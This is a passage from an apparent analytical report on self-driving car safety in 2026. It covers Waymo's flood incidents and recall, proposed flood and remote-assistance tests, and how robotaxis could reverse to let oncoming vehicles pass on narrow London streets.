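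The rainfall figures should be equivalent natural rainfall along the car's path, once a facility can calculate it for these intensities. Until then, testers should measure the rain along that path and publish the drop sizes with the results. The last test needs rain over a distance of more than 100 metres, so it would have to use a natural storm or recorded rain fed into the car's software.

Sixty runs without a failure would put an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the failure rate in that situation, if the runs are independent. The testers should spread the runs over several days and start again if the company changes the software. A limit of 5 per cent is still high when a failure could kill a pedestrian. For the two heavy-rain pedestrian tests, 300 runs each without a failure would lower the limit to 1 per cent, but would take another 80 hours on the track.

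## Flooded roads and the decision to stop driving

The rain tests described so far take place on surfaces that drain. In a real storm, water also collects in dips and underpasses, and a car that reaches it has to drive through, turn back or stop. Several times in 2026, Waymo's cars either drove into water they could not cross or stopped in traffic next to water that human drivers were getting through.

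### San Antonio and recall 26E026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its defect notice to the American regulator, NHTSA. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water then swept it into a creek, according to the San Francisco news site SFist.

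Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 automated driving systems, one for every Waymo vehicle that could drive without a human. Waymo described a narrow defect, in which a car on a higher-speed road may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. In San Antonio, then, the sensors detected the water, but the software responded to it incorrectly.

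As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the places and conditions in which a fast road was likely to flood, which narrowed their operational design domain. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls the remedy a software update, but the recall report does not mention any change to what a car does once it reaches floodwater.

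NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the final remedy as not supplied and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. No amended report appears to be public as of early December, so outsiders cannot tell what the final remedy does or whether it exists. On 23 November, the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still mentioned only the tighter weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on more software safeguards.

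Waymo moved much faster on its recall over freeway construction zones. It decided on that recall on 8 June and had new software on all its driverless cars by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Flooding may be a harder problem, or Waymo may consider the weather limits good enough for now.

Even a completed remedy would need checking. NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

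### Atlanta: water before the warning

The interim remedy relied on knowing in advance where and when roads might flood. This approach failed in Atlanta on the afternoon of 20 May, a month after the San Antonio event, when heavy rain and clogged drains flooded streets across the city. An empty Waymo got stuck in the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own triggers for restricting service took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

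Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the local newspaper AJC, was riding in another Waymo in Atlanta when it got stuck three times, so her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars passed more easily on the left. An agent reversed it out again.

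Knudsen's account suggests that the recall covers only part of the problem. The recall concerns higher-speed roads, but the car Knudsen describes drove into water in a church car park. It entered the water at normal speed, whereas the car in San Antonio slowed down.

Waymo told AJC that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". It blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm" and said that official alerts were just one of the inputs it uses to monitor the weather. It said it would use the event to improve how its cars detect and avoid flash floods. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main.

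The company suspended service in several cities that month. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports six, while Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) lists five: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

### San Francisco: a storm that Waymo saw coming

Waymo had more warning before the storm that hit San Francisco on 18 November. A spokesperson said the company had tracked it for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with emergency managers. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five Waymos still got stranded on flooded streets.

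At about 10:20 that morning, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to traffic. Another rider, Edward Frazer, wrote that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half and that it had pulled over more than ten times. A third, Amy Gutiérrez, sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote operators managed to move her car into the right-hand lane.

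Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day. Robotaxis can still be on the streets during a pause in service. Infobae reports that some empty Waymos were driving to charging stations that night.

Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain that day, the most for that date since 1918. If it had all fallen within six hours, the average would have been about 10 millimetres per hour, well within the range of the sample rain tests for London. Yet floodwater reportedly reached a depth of about three feet in part of the Mission District. Flood depth depends on drains, slopes and earlier rain as well as rainfall intensity. A car limited to driving in rain of up to 20 millimetres per hour can therefore still meet water deep enough to float it, so an operational design domain needs a separate limit on the depth of standing water, in centimetres.

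Before the next storms, Waymo paused all Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, citing storm forecasts, official advisories and king tides, the highest tides of the year. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote. It did not say when rides would resume.

### What can go wrong at the water's edge

A car may not detect water at all. Still water acts somewhat like a mirror, so it can reflect a lidar pulse away from the car and show a camera a reflection of the sky or the buildings opposite. Knudsen thought her car had not sensed the water ahead. That would explain why it drove in at normal speed, though the car may instead have detected the water and classified it as a puddle.

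Judging depth is harder than detecting water, because the surface looks much the same whether the road is 5 centimetres below it or 50. Suppose a car weighs 2,000 kilograms and has a floor of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. Until water leaks in, each centimetre of depth above floor level displaces 80 litres and supports 80 kilograms of the car's weight. In 30 centimetres of water, the tyres carry only 800 kilograms, so the car has 40 per cent of its usual wet-road grip. A strong current could push it sideways at that depth, and it floats once the water reaches 40 centimetres.

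A car with a detailed map could estimate the water's depth from road heights. If the edge of a still pool is 40 centimetres above the lowest point of the road, the water at that point is 40 centimetres deep, unless the flood has washed the road away. A car without such a map could judge the depth by how far the water comes up the wheels of the vehicle in front. Either method might have led Knudsen's car to take the left-hand lane.

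In San Antonio, Waymo's software identified the water as possibly too deep to cross, but the car still drove on. Detecting deep water therefore doesn't ensure that a car will stop, and improving the sensors may leave the fault in place. For every run, testers should ask for both the software's estimate of the water and its decision.

Forecasts and alerts can keep most of a fleet away from most floods, but the car also needs to make a sensible decision when there is no warning. Atlanta's flood came before the alerts, and no weather alert would cover a burst water main.

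A car that correctly decides not to enter floodwater can still stop in a bad place if it follows the usual fallback of pulling over or halting in the lane. The road is often lowest at the kerb, a car park may be under water, and a stationary car can block the only lane left for fire engines.

### Entering floods or halting at puddles

In early May, between the San Antonio and Atlanta floods, a Waymo in Austin stopped at water on North Lamar and held up traffic. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. SFist suggests that the defect behind the recall was an overcorrection for earlier software that made cars stop at small puddles. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because any change that makes a car less likely to stop at puddles can also make it more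 likely to enter floods.

One of the two errors is much worse than the other. In the table below, a needless stop with another lane open has a severity of 1, and the other values are invented for illustration.

| Error | Example from 2026 | Main harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters water it cannot cross | San Antonio, 20 April | Loss of control; a passenger could drown | 500 |
| Stops at passable water, with another lane open | Austin, early May | Delay; risk of a rear-end crash | 1 |
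| Stops at passable water in one of the last usable lanes | San Francisco, 18 November | Blocked street; delay to ambulances and fire engines | 20 |

Suppose the car puts the probability that the water is too deep at p. If F is the cost of entering a flood and S the cost of a needless stop, driving on has an expected cost of pF and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. Stopping is the better choice when:

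p > S / (F + S)

The threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 per cent, when another lane is open, and 20/520, or about 4 per cent, in one of the last usable lanes. A car that follows this rule will stop at many puddles, because even a small chance of deep water outweighs the delay. One fixed level of caution doesn't suit every street, because the threshold depends on which other lanes are usable.

Few people would want to ride in a car that accepts a 3 per cent chance of driving into a flood to keep traffic moving. The car can avoid this trade-off if it has more options than driving on or stopping. If it detects the water 60 metres away, it may be able to turn into a side street or wait where others can pass. It could also edge forwards and back out if the water gets deeper, as some human drivers do. Slowing down in San Antonio may have been meant to allow this, but edging forwards only works in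 still water.

A company faces a similar trade-off when it decides whether to pause a whole fleet. Cars get stranded with people inside if it pauses too late, but pausing too early leaves riders without the service, and some of them will drive themselves instead. On 23 November, the day Waymo's pause began, Lurie was advising residents to finish errands and holiday travel before the worst of the weather, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Even so, an early pause was reasonable five days after the earlier strandings. Pausing early also keeps storm miles out of the crash record, which affects the statistics as described earlier.

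### How human drivers fared

Human drivers also did badly in some of the same floods. In Atlanta, the water completely submerged several ordinary cars, and the authorities closed the northbound lanes of the city's main freeway at one overpass. In San Francisco, firefighters rescued two people from cars at a flooded junction at about 10:35 a.m., a quarter of an hour after the Waymo stopped on Oak Street. The published accounts of the 2026 floods mention no injuries to Waymo passengers.

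Human drivers in Austin and under the bridge in Atlanta also got through water that stopped a Waymo. They could watch the car in front and choose the shallower lane, and they could drive onto a pavement or turn round without asking anyone.

None of this shows whether human drivers or Waymos did better overall, because nobody has published how many of each reached each flood. Videos are a poor substitute because a stranded robotaxi is more likely to go viral than a stranded human-driven car. A researcher could answer part of the question with a traffic camera at a junction that often floods. They could record whether each approaching vehicle crossed, turned back, got stuck, or stopped and blocked the road, then compare the shares for robotaxis and human drivers.

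### Staging a flood

To test how a car decides whether to drive into floodwater, testers can fill a dip in a test track to a known depth. They should use the same dip for shallow and deep water, in random order, so that the car cannot identify the deep water from its surroundings. To avoid sinking the car, they can fit a separate control that brakes it at the water's edge in the deep-water runs, and the car fails if that control has to act. The depths and pass conditions below are illustrative.

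| Water | Situation | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | One lane, no way round | Slows and crosses without stopping |
| 20 cm on the right, 3 cm on the left | Two lanes in the same direction | Crosses in the left-hand lane |
| 40 cm | Side street 30 m before the water | Leaves by the side street |
| 40 cm | 40 mph road at night, no way round | Stops with all wheels out of the water and warns traffic behind |
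| 40 cm | A tall lorry ahead drives through | Does not follow it |
| 40 cm | Dry day, no weather alert | Stops or turns back, as it would in a storm |

The shallow runs are as important as the deep ones, because without them a car that stops for all water would get a perfect score. The lorry tests whether the car copies the vehicle in front without allowing for its height. The dry-day run tests the car on AJC's question about a burst water main.

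Still water in a test dip lacks the current that swept away the San Antonio car. It is also cleaner than floodwater, which can hide an open manhole. Some proving grounds may be able to pump water across the track. Even so, it would be sensible to test fast-flowing water only in simulation and require the car to keep out of it at any depth above a few centimetres.

### Late alerts and rain that starts mid-trip

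The system that pauses the fleet needs its own test, most of which can be done without driving. Testers use past storms for which they know which streets flooded and when, and feed the forecasts, alerts and rain readings into the company's software with their original timing. They repeat each storm with the official alerts an hour late, and again with no alerts. The main result is the number of cars that would have been on a street when it flooded.

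The set should also include storms that caused no flooding. Suppose a city has records of 40 heavy storms, four of which flooded its streets. A company could avoid all four floods by pausing its service in every storm, so it should report how many of the other 36 storms also led to a pause.

When one car detects deep water, the company can close that street to the rest of the fleet. Testers can enter a false report of deep water and time how long it takes for every other car to avoid the street. A car travelling at 20 mph covers five miles in 15 minutes, so it could reach several flooded streets before a slow update arrives.

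Rain that begins during a trip is harder to handle, because the company can't keep the car in the depot. A tester could start a simulated trip in dry weather, raise the rainfall from zero to 40 millimetres per hour over ten minutes, and flood the low streets on the route. Under the sample matrix for London, a car had to end its trip and park clear of traffic within two minutes when rain exceeded its limit. Knudsen's visit to the church car park shows that this requirement is not strict enough. The car should also have to park on ground that is unlikely to flood, where the passenger can get out safely.

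Testers should also limit the number of attempts. Each of the ten or more stops on Frazer's ride may have been reasonable, but together they left him in a car for an hour and a half without reaching his destination. After a second or third stop, the company should have to end the trip at a safe place and arrange another way home. In Atlanta, Knudsen's car first displayed an estimated wait of 54 minutes for roadside help. After she spoke to an agent, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes.

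### When every car asks for help at once

Remote assistance works well when cars run into trouble one at a time. But in December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled in parts of the city. According to SFist, Waymo said that many cars had sent requests at once for its remote staff to confirm how to cross junctions without working signals, and that the staff could not keep up.

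A flood can cause the same kind of surge, since one storm puts many cars in trouble within minutes. During the November storm, Frazer could not get through to support and guessed that too many people were calling. He may have been right, but that does not prove that remote assistance was overloaded, because the staff who talk to riders may not be the staff who assist the cars.

A flood can quickly overload the remote staff who help self-driving cars. Suppose a company has 300 cars in a city and ten remote staff. On a normal day, each car needs help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes to answer. That is 60 requests an hour, enough to keep two people busy. In a flood, each car needs help after every 30 minutes of driving, and each request takes five minutes because the situations are harder. The ten staff can then answer 120 requests an hour. Since each answer lets a car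 drive for another 30 minutes, only about 60 cars can be moving at any moment. Another ten are being helped, and the remaining 230 are waiting, for nearly two hours on average. The company would need at least 43 staff to avoid a long queue.

Hiring that many people for a few storms a year would be expensive, and there are cheaper remedies. The company can take cars off the road before the queue builds up. It can also let a person who sees that a street is flooded close it to the whole fleet. The best remedy is a car that can leave the traffic lane without a person's approval.

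To test this, a company could run an unannounced drill in its real control room with the usual number of staff on shift. Simulated cars would send questions based on recordings from the power cut and the 2026 floods, at a rate that rises from normal to 20 times normal within ten minutes. A few real cars on a closed track would join the same queue, and testers would cut the mobile connection to some of them, as a storm can.

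The testers should measure how long each car waits for an answer and whether it blocks a lane while waiting. They should also check that the staff's answers are correct, because someone in a hurry may send a car into deep water. A reasonable target is that 95 per cent of cars get a correct answer within two minutes and no car blocks a lane for more than five minutes. The result applies only to the number of cars and staff in the drill, so a company that doubles its fleet should have to repeat the drill.

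## Reversing to let an oncoming vehicle pass

Even on a dry day, a self-driving car can block a street if it meets a van between two rows of parked vehicles, where there is room for only one. One vehicle then has to reverse to a gap where they can pass. London drivers settle who reverses in what The Irish Times calls "an unspoken language". A self-driving car that cannot take part is unlikely to hit anything, but it may stay stuck until a person helps.

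### The steps of a meeting

Suppose a self-driving car is halfway along such a street when a van turns in at the far end. The car has to get through eight steps:

1. Recognise that the two vehicles cannot pass. The car compares the free width ahead with the combined width of both vehicles. It should do this early, because a car that has not yet left a gap can wait there, and then nobody has to reverse.
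2. Find a meeting gap. Some gaps are behind the car, so it needs a record of the parked vehicles it has already passed.
3. Settle who yields. The car has to predict whether the van's driver will wait, reverse or keep coming.
4. Signal the decision. The car's reversing lights are at the back, where the van's driver cannot see them, so the clearest signal is often the movement itself.
5. Check behind. A cyclist or another car may have followed the self-driving car into the street. If a car is close behind, it has to back up first.
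6. Reverse to the gap, steering between the parked vehicles and watching for people who step out.
7. Wait, far enough over for the van to pass, until any vehicles following the van have passed too.
8. Drive on, after checking that nothing else has entered the street.

A failure at almost any of these steps looks the same to a bystander, because the car stands still. A car that never detected the gap needs a different fix from one that detected it but predicted that the van would reverse. The company's log of the encounter is therefore much more informative than a bystander's video.

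### What the Highway Code settles

*Highway Code rule 155* covers some of these steps for British drivers on single-track roads, which are "only wide enough for one vehicle". A driver who sees an oncoming vehicle should pull into a passing place on the left, or wait opposite one on the right so that the other driver can pull in. Drivers should give way to road users coming uphill whenever they can and, if necessary, reverse to a passing place. An older government copy of the rule, The Highway Code's *Country Roads*, refers only to "vehicles coming uphill", so the newer wording also covers cyclists.

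Under Rule 202 in The Highway Code's *Reversing*, drivers should check their mirrors, the blind spot and the road behind, particularly for children. They should then reverse slowly, looking mainly through the rear window and allowing for the front of the vehicle to swing out. If they cannot see clearly, they should get someone to guide them. A driverless car has nobody on board to get out and guide it, so a dirty rear camera is a good reason for it not to start reversing.

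Under rule 203, which *Using the road* reproduces with its legal basis, drivers "MUST NOT" reverse further than necessary. The car should therefore normally use the nearest adequate gap, even if there is a roomier one further back. Rule 201, which forbids reversing from a side road into a main road, can conflict with rule 155. If the car has just turned off a main road and meets a van 10 metres into a narrow street, the junction may be the only space behind the car. The van's driver may then have to reverse instead.

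Rule 155 does not settle who reverses on a level street. It does not mention which vehicle is closer to a gap, how many vehicles are queuing behind each, or how much harder a lorry is to reverse than a car. Even a driver coming uphill cannot insist on going first, because the rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance", according to The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*. Rule 103, on the same page, requires clear signals that will not confuse others, but doesn't provide one that means "I will back up".

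A London street lined with parked cars may not count as a single-track road, because the road is wide enough for two vehicles. It has no marked passing places, and the gaps between parked cars change as people park and drive away. Careful drivers follow much the same routine there as on a country lane, but a developer who programmed only the text of rule 155 would leave out most of that routine.

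### The geometry of a 7-metre street

A street 7.0 metres wide from kerb to kerb, with cars 1.9 metres wide parked along both sides, has a free width of 7.0 − 2 × 1.9 = 3.2 metres. A self-driving car that is 2.1 metres wide including its mirrors has 0.55 metres to spare on each side when it drives down the middle.

Two vehicles of that width need 0.3 metres between them and 0.3 metres on each outer side, for a total of 2 × 2.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.1 metres. They can therefore pass each other only where one side of the street is empty, which leaves a free width of 7.0 − 1.9 = 5.1 metres.

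That leaves no spare width. If the waiting car stops 0.6 metres from the kerb instead of 0.3, the other driver has only 0.15 metres on each side. If the oncoming vehicle is a van 2.4 metres wide, each of the three clearances shrinks to 0.2 metres. The waiting car therefore has to measure the oncoming vehicle as well as the gap.

The gap also has to be long enough to steer into. To move sideways, a car turns one way and then back by the same angle θ, following two arcs of radius R:

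sideways movement = 2R(1 − cos θ)

distance along the street = 2R sin θ

Suppose the tightest radius is 5 metres, measured at the middle of the rear axle. To move over by 1.9 metres, the width of a parked car, θ has to be about 36 degrees, and the car uses 5.9 metres of road. A car that drives in forwards and leaves at the other end has to do this twice, so it needs a gap about 12 metres long. A car that reverses in and leaves the way it came needs room for only one such curve, plus about a metre for its rear overhang, so a gap of about 7 metres is enough. A car that can reverse therefore has more gaps to choose from.

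If the gap is 30 metres behind the car, reversing there at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, takes 20 seconds. If the van then takes ten seconds to pass and the car takes another six to cover the same 30 metres forwards, the meeting delays the car by about 36 seconds. If there were a gap 10 metres behind the van, its driver could reverse there at the same speed in under seven seconds.

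Reversing faster would save time, but the car has to stop for anyone who steps out behind it. With a half-second delay before braking and dry-road grip, it stops within 0.9 metres from 1.5 metres per second and within 2.2 metres from 3 metres per second.

The steering also has to be accurate. If the car points one degree off line and does not correct, it drifts 0.52 metres over 30 metres, which uses up nearly all the room on one side. The car also takes up more width when it is at an angle. A rectangular car 4.7 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, at an angle θ to the street, takes up 2.1 cos θ + 4.7 sin θ metres of the street's width. That is 2.9 metres at 10 degrees and the full 3.2 metres at about 14.

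### A planner that looks for gaps

Researchers have automated much of this geometry. Zhang, Guang and colleagues (2024), in *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles*, describe a planner for narrow roads called SM-NR. It assumes that each vehicle keeps as close to its own side of the road as its steering allows, and finds the places where two vehicles driving like this could pass:

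1. The planner treats each parked vehicle as a rectangle. For each corner that the car has to get round, it draws the tightest path out from the kerb, past the corner and back, using arcs like those above.
2. It joins these paths into one line for the middle of the car's rear axle. Where two parked vehicles are too close for the car to return to the kerb between them, a connecting curve links the two paths.
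3. It widens the line by the size of the car's body. The result is the car's expanded boundary, which marks how far into the road the car must reach at each point.
4. It does the same for the oncoming vehicle, starting from the other kerb.
5. It compares the two boundaries all along the road. Where they overlap, the vehicles cannot pass. Where they do not, there is a meeting gap.

On the 7-metre street, a car right beside the vehicles parked on its left reaches 1.9 + 2.1 = 4.0 metres from the left kerb. An oncoming car right beside the opposite row comes within 3.0 metres of the left kerb, so the two cars' boundaries overlap by a metre. Beside a long enough empty stretch on the left, the first car reaches only 2.1 metres from the kerb, which leaves 0.9 metres between the boundaries, enough for three clearances of 0.3 metres.

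The planner then predicts where the vehicles will meet if both keep their present speeds. If that point is in a gap, it picks that gap. If the point is between two gaps, the car has to slow down for the nearer one or speed up for the farther one. The planner scores both and picks the lower cost:

cost = α(−w₁ × length + w₂ × distance − w₃ × repeats − w₄ × lane)

Length is the length of the gap, and distance is how far the gap is from the predicted meeting point. Repeats is how many of the last ten decisions chose this gap, and lane records whether the car can stay on its own side. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each item matters. The multiplier α is 0.9 for the gap chosen last time and 1 for any other, which is meant to stop the car from switching back and forth between gaps. When choosing between reversing to a gap behind and accelerating to one ahead, the planner also multiplies the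 cost of reversing by a number below 1, to favour reversing as the safer option.

Both discounts can backfire when a cost is negative, which is possible because the formula subtracts three of its four terms. Multiplying by a number below 1 lowers a positive cost but raises a negative one. Suppose the previously chosen gap has a cost of 10 and another gap has a cost of 9.5. A multiplier of 0.9 cuts the 10 to 9, so the car keeps its previous choice. If the costs are −10 and −9.5, the same multiplier raises −10 to −9, and the car switches to the worse gap. The planner rarely changed its choice in the published tests, so the problem may not have arisen there, but developers who reuse the formula should check the signs of the costs.

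### Seven ways to use a gap

Once the planner has a gap, it generates up to seven candidate trajectories. One runs along the middle of the free space. The other six are the three manoeuvres below, each done once on the car's own side of the road and once on the other side.

| Manoeuvre | What the car does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | Drives forward close to that side, up to the last point where the vehicles can pass | The gap is long enough to drive into |
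| Back up | Drives past part of the gap, then reverses into it | The gap is short but there is time |
| Cut in | Turns into the gap nose first and stops at an angle | The oncoming vehicle is close or fast |

The planner shortens each trajectory to save time. The car must still be able to steer along the path, stay between the expanded boundaries and avoid the oncoming vehicle at every moment. The type of manoeuvre must also stay the same, so that shortening a back-up does not turn it into a cut-in. Zhang and colleagues check this using homology classes. Two paths belong to the same class if no parked vehicle lies between them and the car's final headings fall within the same quarter-turn.

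When nothing is coming, the car drives along the middle of the road. Otherwise, the planner picks a side. If the oncoming driver has already moved over, it picks the opposite side; if not, it chooses based on the available space. The car then drives past the oncoming vehicle if it can. If it can't, it backs up, or cuts in if there is too little time to back up. Backing up ranks above cutting in because it lets the car set off again sooner.

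When the car backs up or cuts in, it goes only as far into the gap as it has to, and moves further in if the other driver needs more room. In one trial with model cars, a cautious volunteer controlling the oncoming vehicle hesitated to come forward. The planner switched from cutting in to backing up, and the volunteer took this as a sign that the car was yielding and drove past.

### How well the planner did

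Zhang and colleagues compared SM-NR with two other planners in four simulated scenes, with 25 runs in each. P2EG, an earlier narrow-road planner by some of the same researchers, judges gaps by their size without checking whether a car can steer into them. TEB, a general planner for mobile robots, doesn't look for gaps. A run succeeded if the car reached the far end without a collision. The table gives the success rate and the average travel time.

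| Scene | SM-NR | P2EG | TEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large gap | 96%, 18.7 s | 88%, 20.3 s | 80%, 20.7 s |
| Choice of two gaps | 92%, 19.9 s | 80%, 28.9 s | 20%, 31.0 s |
| Very narrow road and gaps | 92%, 22.3 s | 76%, 31.8 s | 12%, 30.3 s |
| Gap on the other side of the road | 88%, 28.5 s | 68%, 40.6 s | 4%, 38.6 s |

Across all four scenes, SM-NR succeeded in 92 runs out of 100, P2EG in 78 and TEB in 29. Looking for gaps that the car can enter seems to help a great deal. But a taxi that failed in 8 meetings out of 100, and had ten such meetings a day, would average eight failures every ten days.

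Volunteers had earlier steered both vehicles smoothly past each other, and in these runs the simulator replayed the oncoming vehicle's movements whatever the planner did. Every planner therefore faced the same traffic, but when a planner chose a different gap from the volunteer's, the oncoming vehicle still moved as if the planner had chosen the volunteer's gap. This mismatch may have caused some of the collisions. A replay also cannot show what happens when each vehicle is waiting for the other.

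The test vehicles also differed greatly from a robotaxi. They were 26 centimetres long and 18.6 wide, with a top speed of half a metre per second. A real car is much longer relative to its width, so it would need a proportionally longer gap. The simulated road was straight and nearly five vehicle widths across, compared with 3.3 for the 7-metre street. The simulator also supplied the positions of the kerbs and vehicles, with some random error added, so the planner did not have to detect them.

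Zhang and colleagues then ran physical models of the same size past cardboard boxes. The planner again received the positions of the boxes, and the oncoming model sent its position and speed by Wi-Fi. Volunteers controlled the oncoming model and could see the whole road from above. In the narrowest layout, the planner avoided a collision in nine meetings out of ten.

When volunteers drove the same layout in place of the planner, two passed at the tight gap, four waited at the end of the road and four hit something. This is weak evidence about drivers, although Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign of human limitations. The volunteers had practised for little more than five minutes with a model car they did not sit in, and the four who waited made a sensible choice.

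It is unclear how much later research has added. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys methods for motorways, slip roads, roundabouts, junctions without signals and racing. Its five settings do not include meetings between vehicles on narrow roads.

It is also unclear whether the learned driving models in today's robotaxis reverse for oncoming traffic. They could in principle, but their training data would have to include drivers reversing to let somebody pass, which must be rare in ordinary driving. The model would also have to output a backward path and keep to it for 20 seconds or more. A company whose software learns from human driving should therefore say how many such reversals its training data contain, and whether it has ever let the software carry one out on the road.

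### Why two cautious cars can get stuck

A car that can reverse perfectly may still not do so if it predicts that the other vehicle will move. *A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) defines a deadlock as a state in which each vehicle is waiting for another. On a long single-track road, two vehicles may detect each other only after both have entered it, so a deadlock can arise without any fault in the sensors or software.

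Game theory helps to explain why caution does not prevent this. Suppose two cars, A and B, meet in the middle of the 7-metre street, each with a gap 30 metres behind it. Each can stay put or reverse. The delays below are invented, and A's delay is listed first.

| | B holds | B reverses |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 180 s, 180 s | 15 s, 40 s |
| A reverses | 40 s, 15 s | 60 s, 60 s |

A loses less time by reversing if B holds, and by holding if B reverses. The table therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither car can do better by changing only its own action. Exactly one car reverses in each. The delays do not determine which car should reverse, because the two are in identical positions.

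Two cars with the same software are especially likely to get this wrong. If the software waits whenever the road ahead isn't clear, both cars wait. If it reverses whenever something blocks the road, both cars reverse, find the road clear, set off again and meet in the same place. Each car's behaviour would look sensible if the other vehicle had a human driver. Two copies of SM-NR might both reverse, but the published tests don't show whether they would, because the oncoming vehicle was always a replay or controlled by a volunteer.

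To break the tie, the cars need some difference between them that both can act on. The Highway Code's uphill rule provides one on a slope. Aoki and Rajkumar propose another in the form of a yielding cost:

cost = s × distance to the nearest passing place + t × number of vehicles behind

The vehicle with the lower total reverses. With s at 1 per metre and t at 25 per vehicle, a self-driving car that is 30 metres from a gap and has nobody behind it has a total of 30. A van that is 10 metres from a gap and has one car behind it has a total of 35. The self-driving car should reverse, even though its gap is three times as far away, because otherwise two drivers would have to back up. The formula ignores slope, so a British version would also need to include the uphill rule.

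Connected vehicles can send each other these costs by radio. In mixed traffic, each automated car has to rely on its own sensors. It calculates how long to wait, watches the other vehicle, and starts to reverse when the time runs out. It often cannot count the vehicles behind it, so the formula uses only whether there is one. In simulation, the method got more traffic through than a baseline protocol did. A human driver will not follow the formula, so the car still has to stop if the van also begins to back up.

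Two cars with identical costs would wait for the same time, so without a radio link they also need some randomness. Suppose each picks a waiting time at random between 0 and 10 seconds, and takes one second to detect that the other has started to reverse. The chance that their waiting times are less than a second apart is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Only one car would therefore reverse at the first attempt about four times in five, and if both did, they could try again.

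A company could avoid deadlock with human drivers by having its cars always reverse, but drivers who learned this would have little reason to yield. On a busy street, one van after another could force the same car to reverse.

### The stand-off near Tower Bridge

The London stand-off mentioned earlier, which ended when safety drivers took over, may have been a deadlock of this kind. It happened about two weeks before Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in the city. According to The Irish Times, Phil Farrelly, the black-cab driver who described it, said he had turned into the resulting traffic jam near Tower Bridge.

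This is one man's account, and he seems to have arrived after the jam had begun. The report does not name the company or companies involved. Farrelly's trade also competes with robotaxis, although he said he was not too worried about his job. The account is still plausible, but it fits equally well whether each car was waiting for the other or neither car's software could reverse in traffic at all.

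The transport writer Christian Wolmar, a self-described long-time sceptic about driverless cars, reports a second sighting. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) recalls overtaking one that was stuck in a single-lane, one-way street. He says it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way, but this is his guess, as he could see only that the driverless car had stopped.

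### Who was reversing in Shoreditch

The best-documented case of a robotaxi reversing in London was on Elder Street, a narrow street on the edge of Shoreditch with a barrier across one end. In May 2026, Waymo test cars woke residents at about 4am by driving in and backing out with a loud warning sound. LBC's *Residents frustrated by 'disturbing' alarm as driver-less car wakes street at 4am* describes footage of one car mounting the kerb as it tried to reverse the length of the street.

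It matters who was in control, because a human's clumsy reversing is not evidence about the software. By then, either a person or the software could have been driving. Carroll (2026), in *Autonomous robo-taxis now driving themselves on British streets*, reported on 14 April that Waymo had begun in the previous few weeks to let its software drive in London, with a person in the driver's seat.

News outlets disagreed about whether the cars in the May incidents were driving themselves. LBC described a self-driving car that had got stuck. *Driverless taxi firm sorry for early-morning noise*, a BBC London report by Gopal and Agbonlahor, said that a safety driver was operating the vehicles to map the streets. But Gopal and Agbonlahor also interviewed a resident, Jenny Black, who had asked one of the drivers what he was doing. She said he told her that the car had brought him there, that he had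 to let it do what it wanted, and that he would take over at the gate.

BBC's *'Lost Waymo test car keeps waking us up'* reports that Waymo gave an explanation in June, after another car had turned up. The company said it had blocked its cars from entering Elder Street, but they had come in by a connecting road that was also a dead end, so its drivers had to "initiate multipoint turns to exit". Chris Lloyd, another resident, said the June car had stopped halfway down the street, tried to reverse, tried to turn round, and then reversed all the way out.

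Most likely, the software drove into the street at least once and a person reversed out. Black's account and Waymo's wording both suggest this, but no source states explicitly who was steering as the cars backed up. The cars kept entering a dead end for weeks, which shows a weakness in routing. None of the reports mentions an oncoming vehicle, so the incidents do not show whether Waymo's software can reverse for one.

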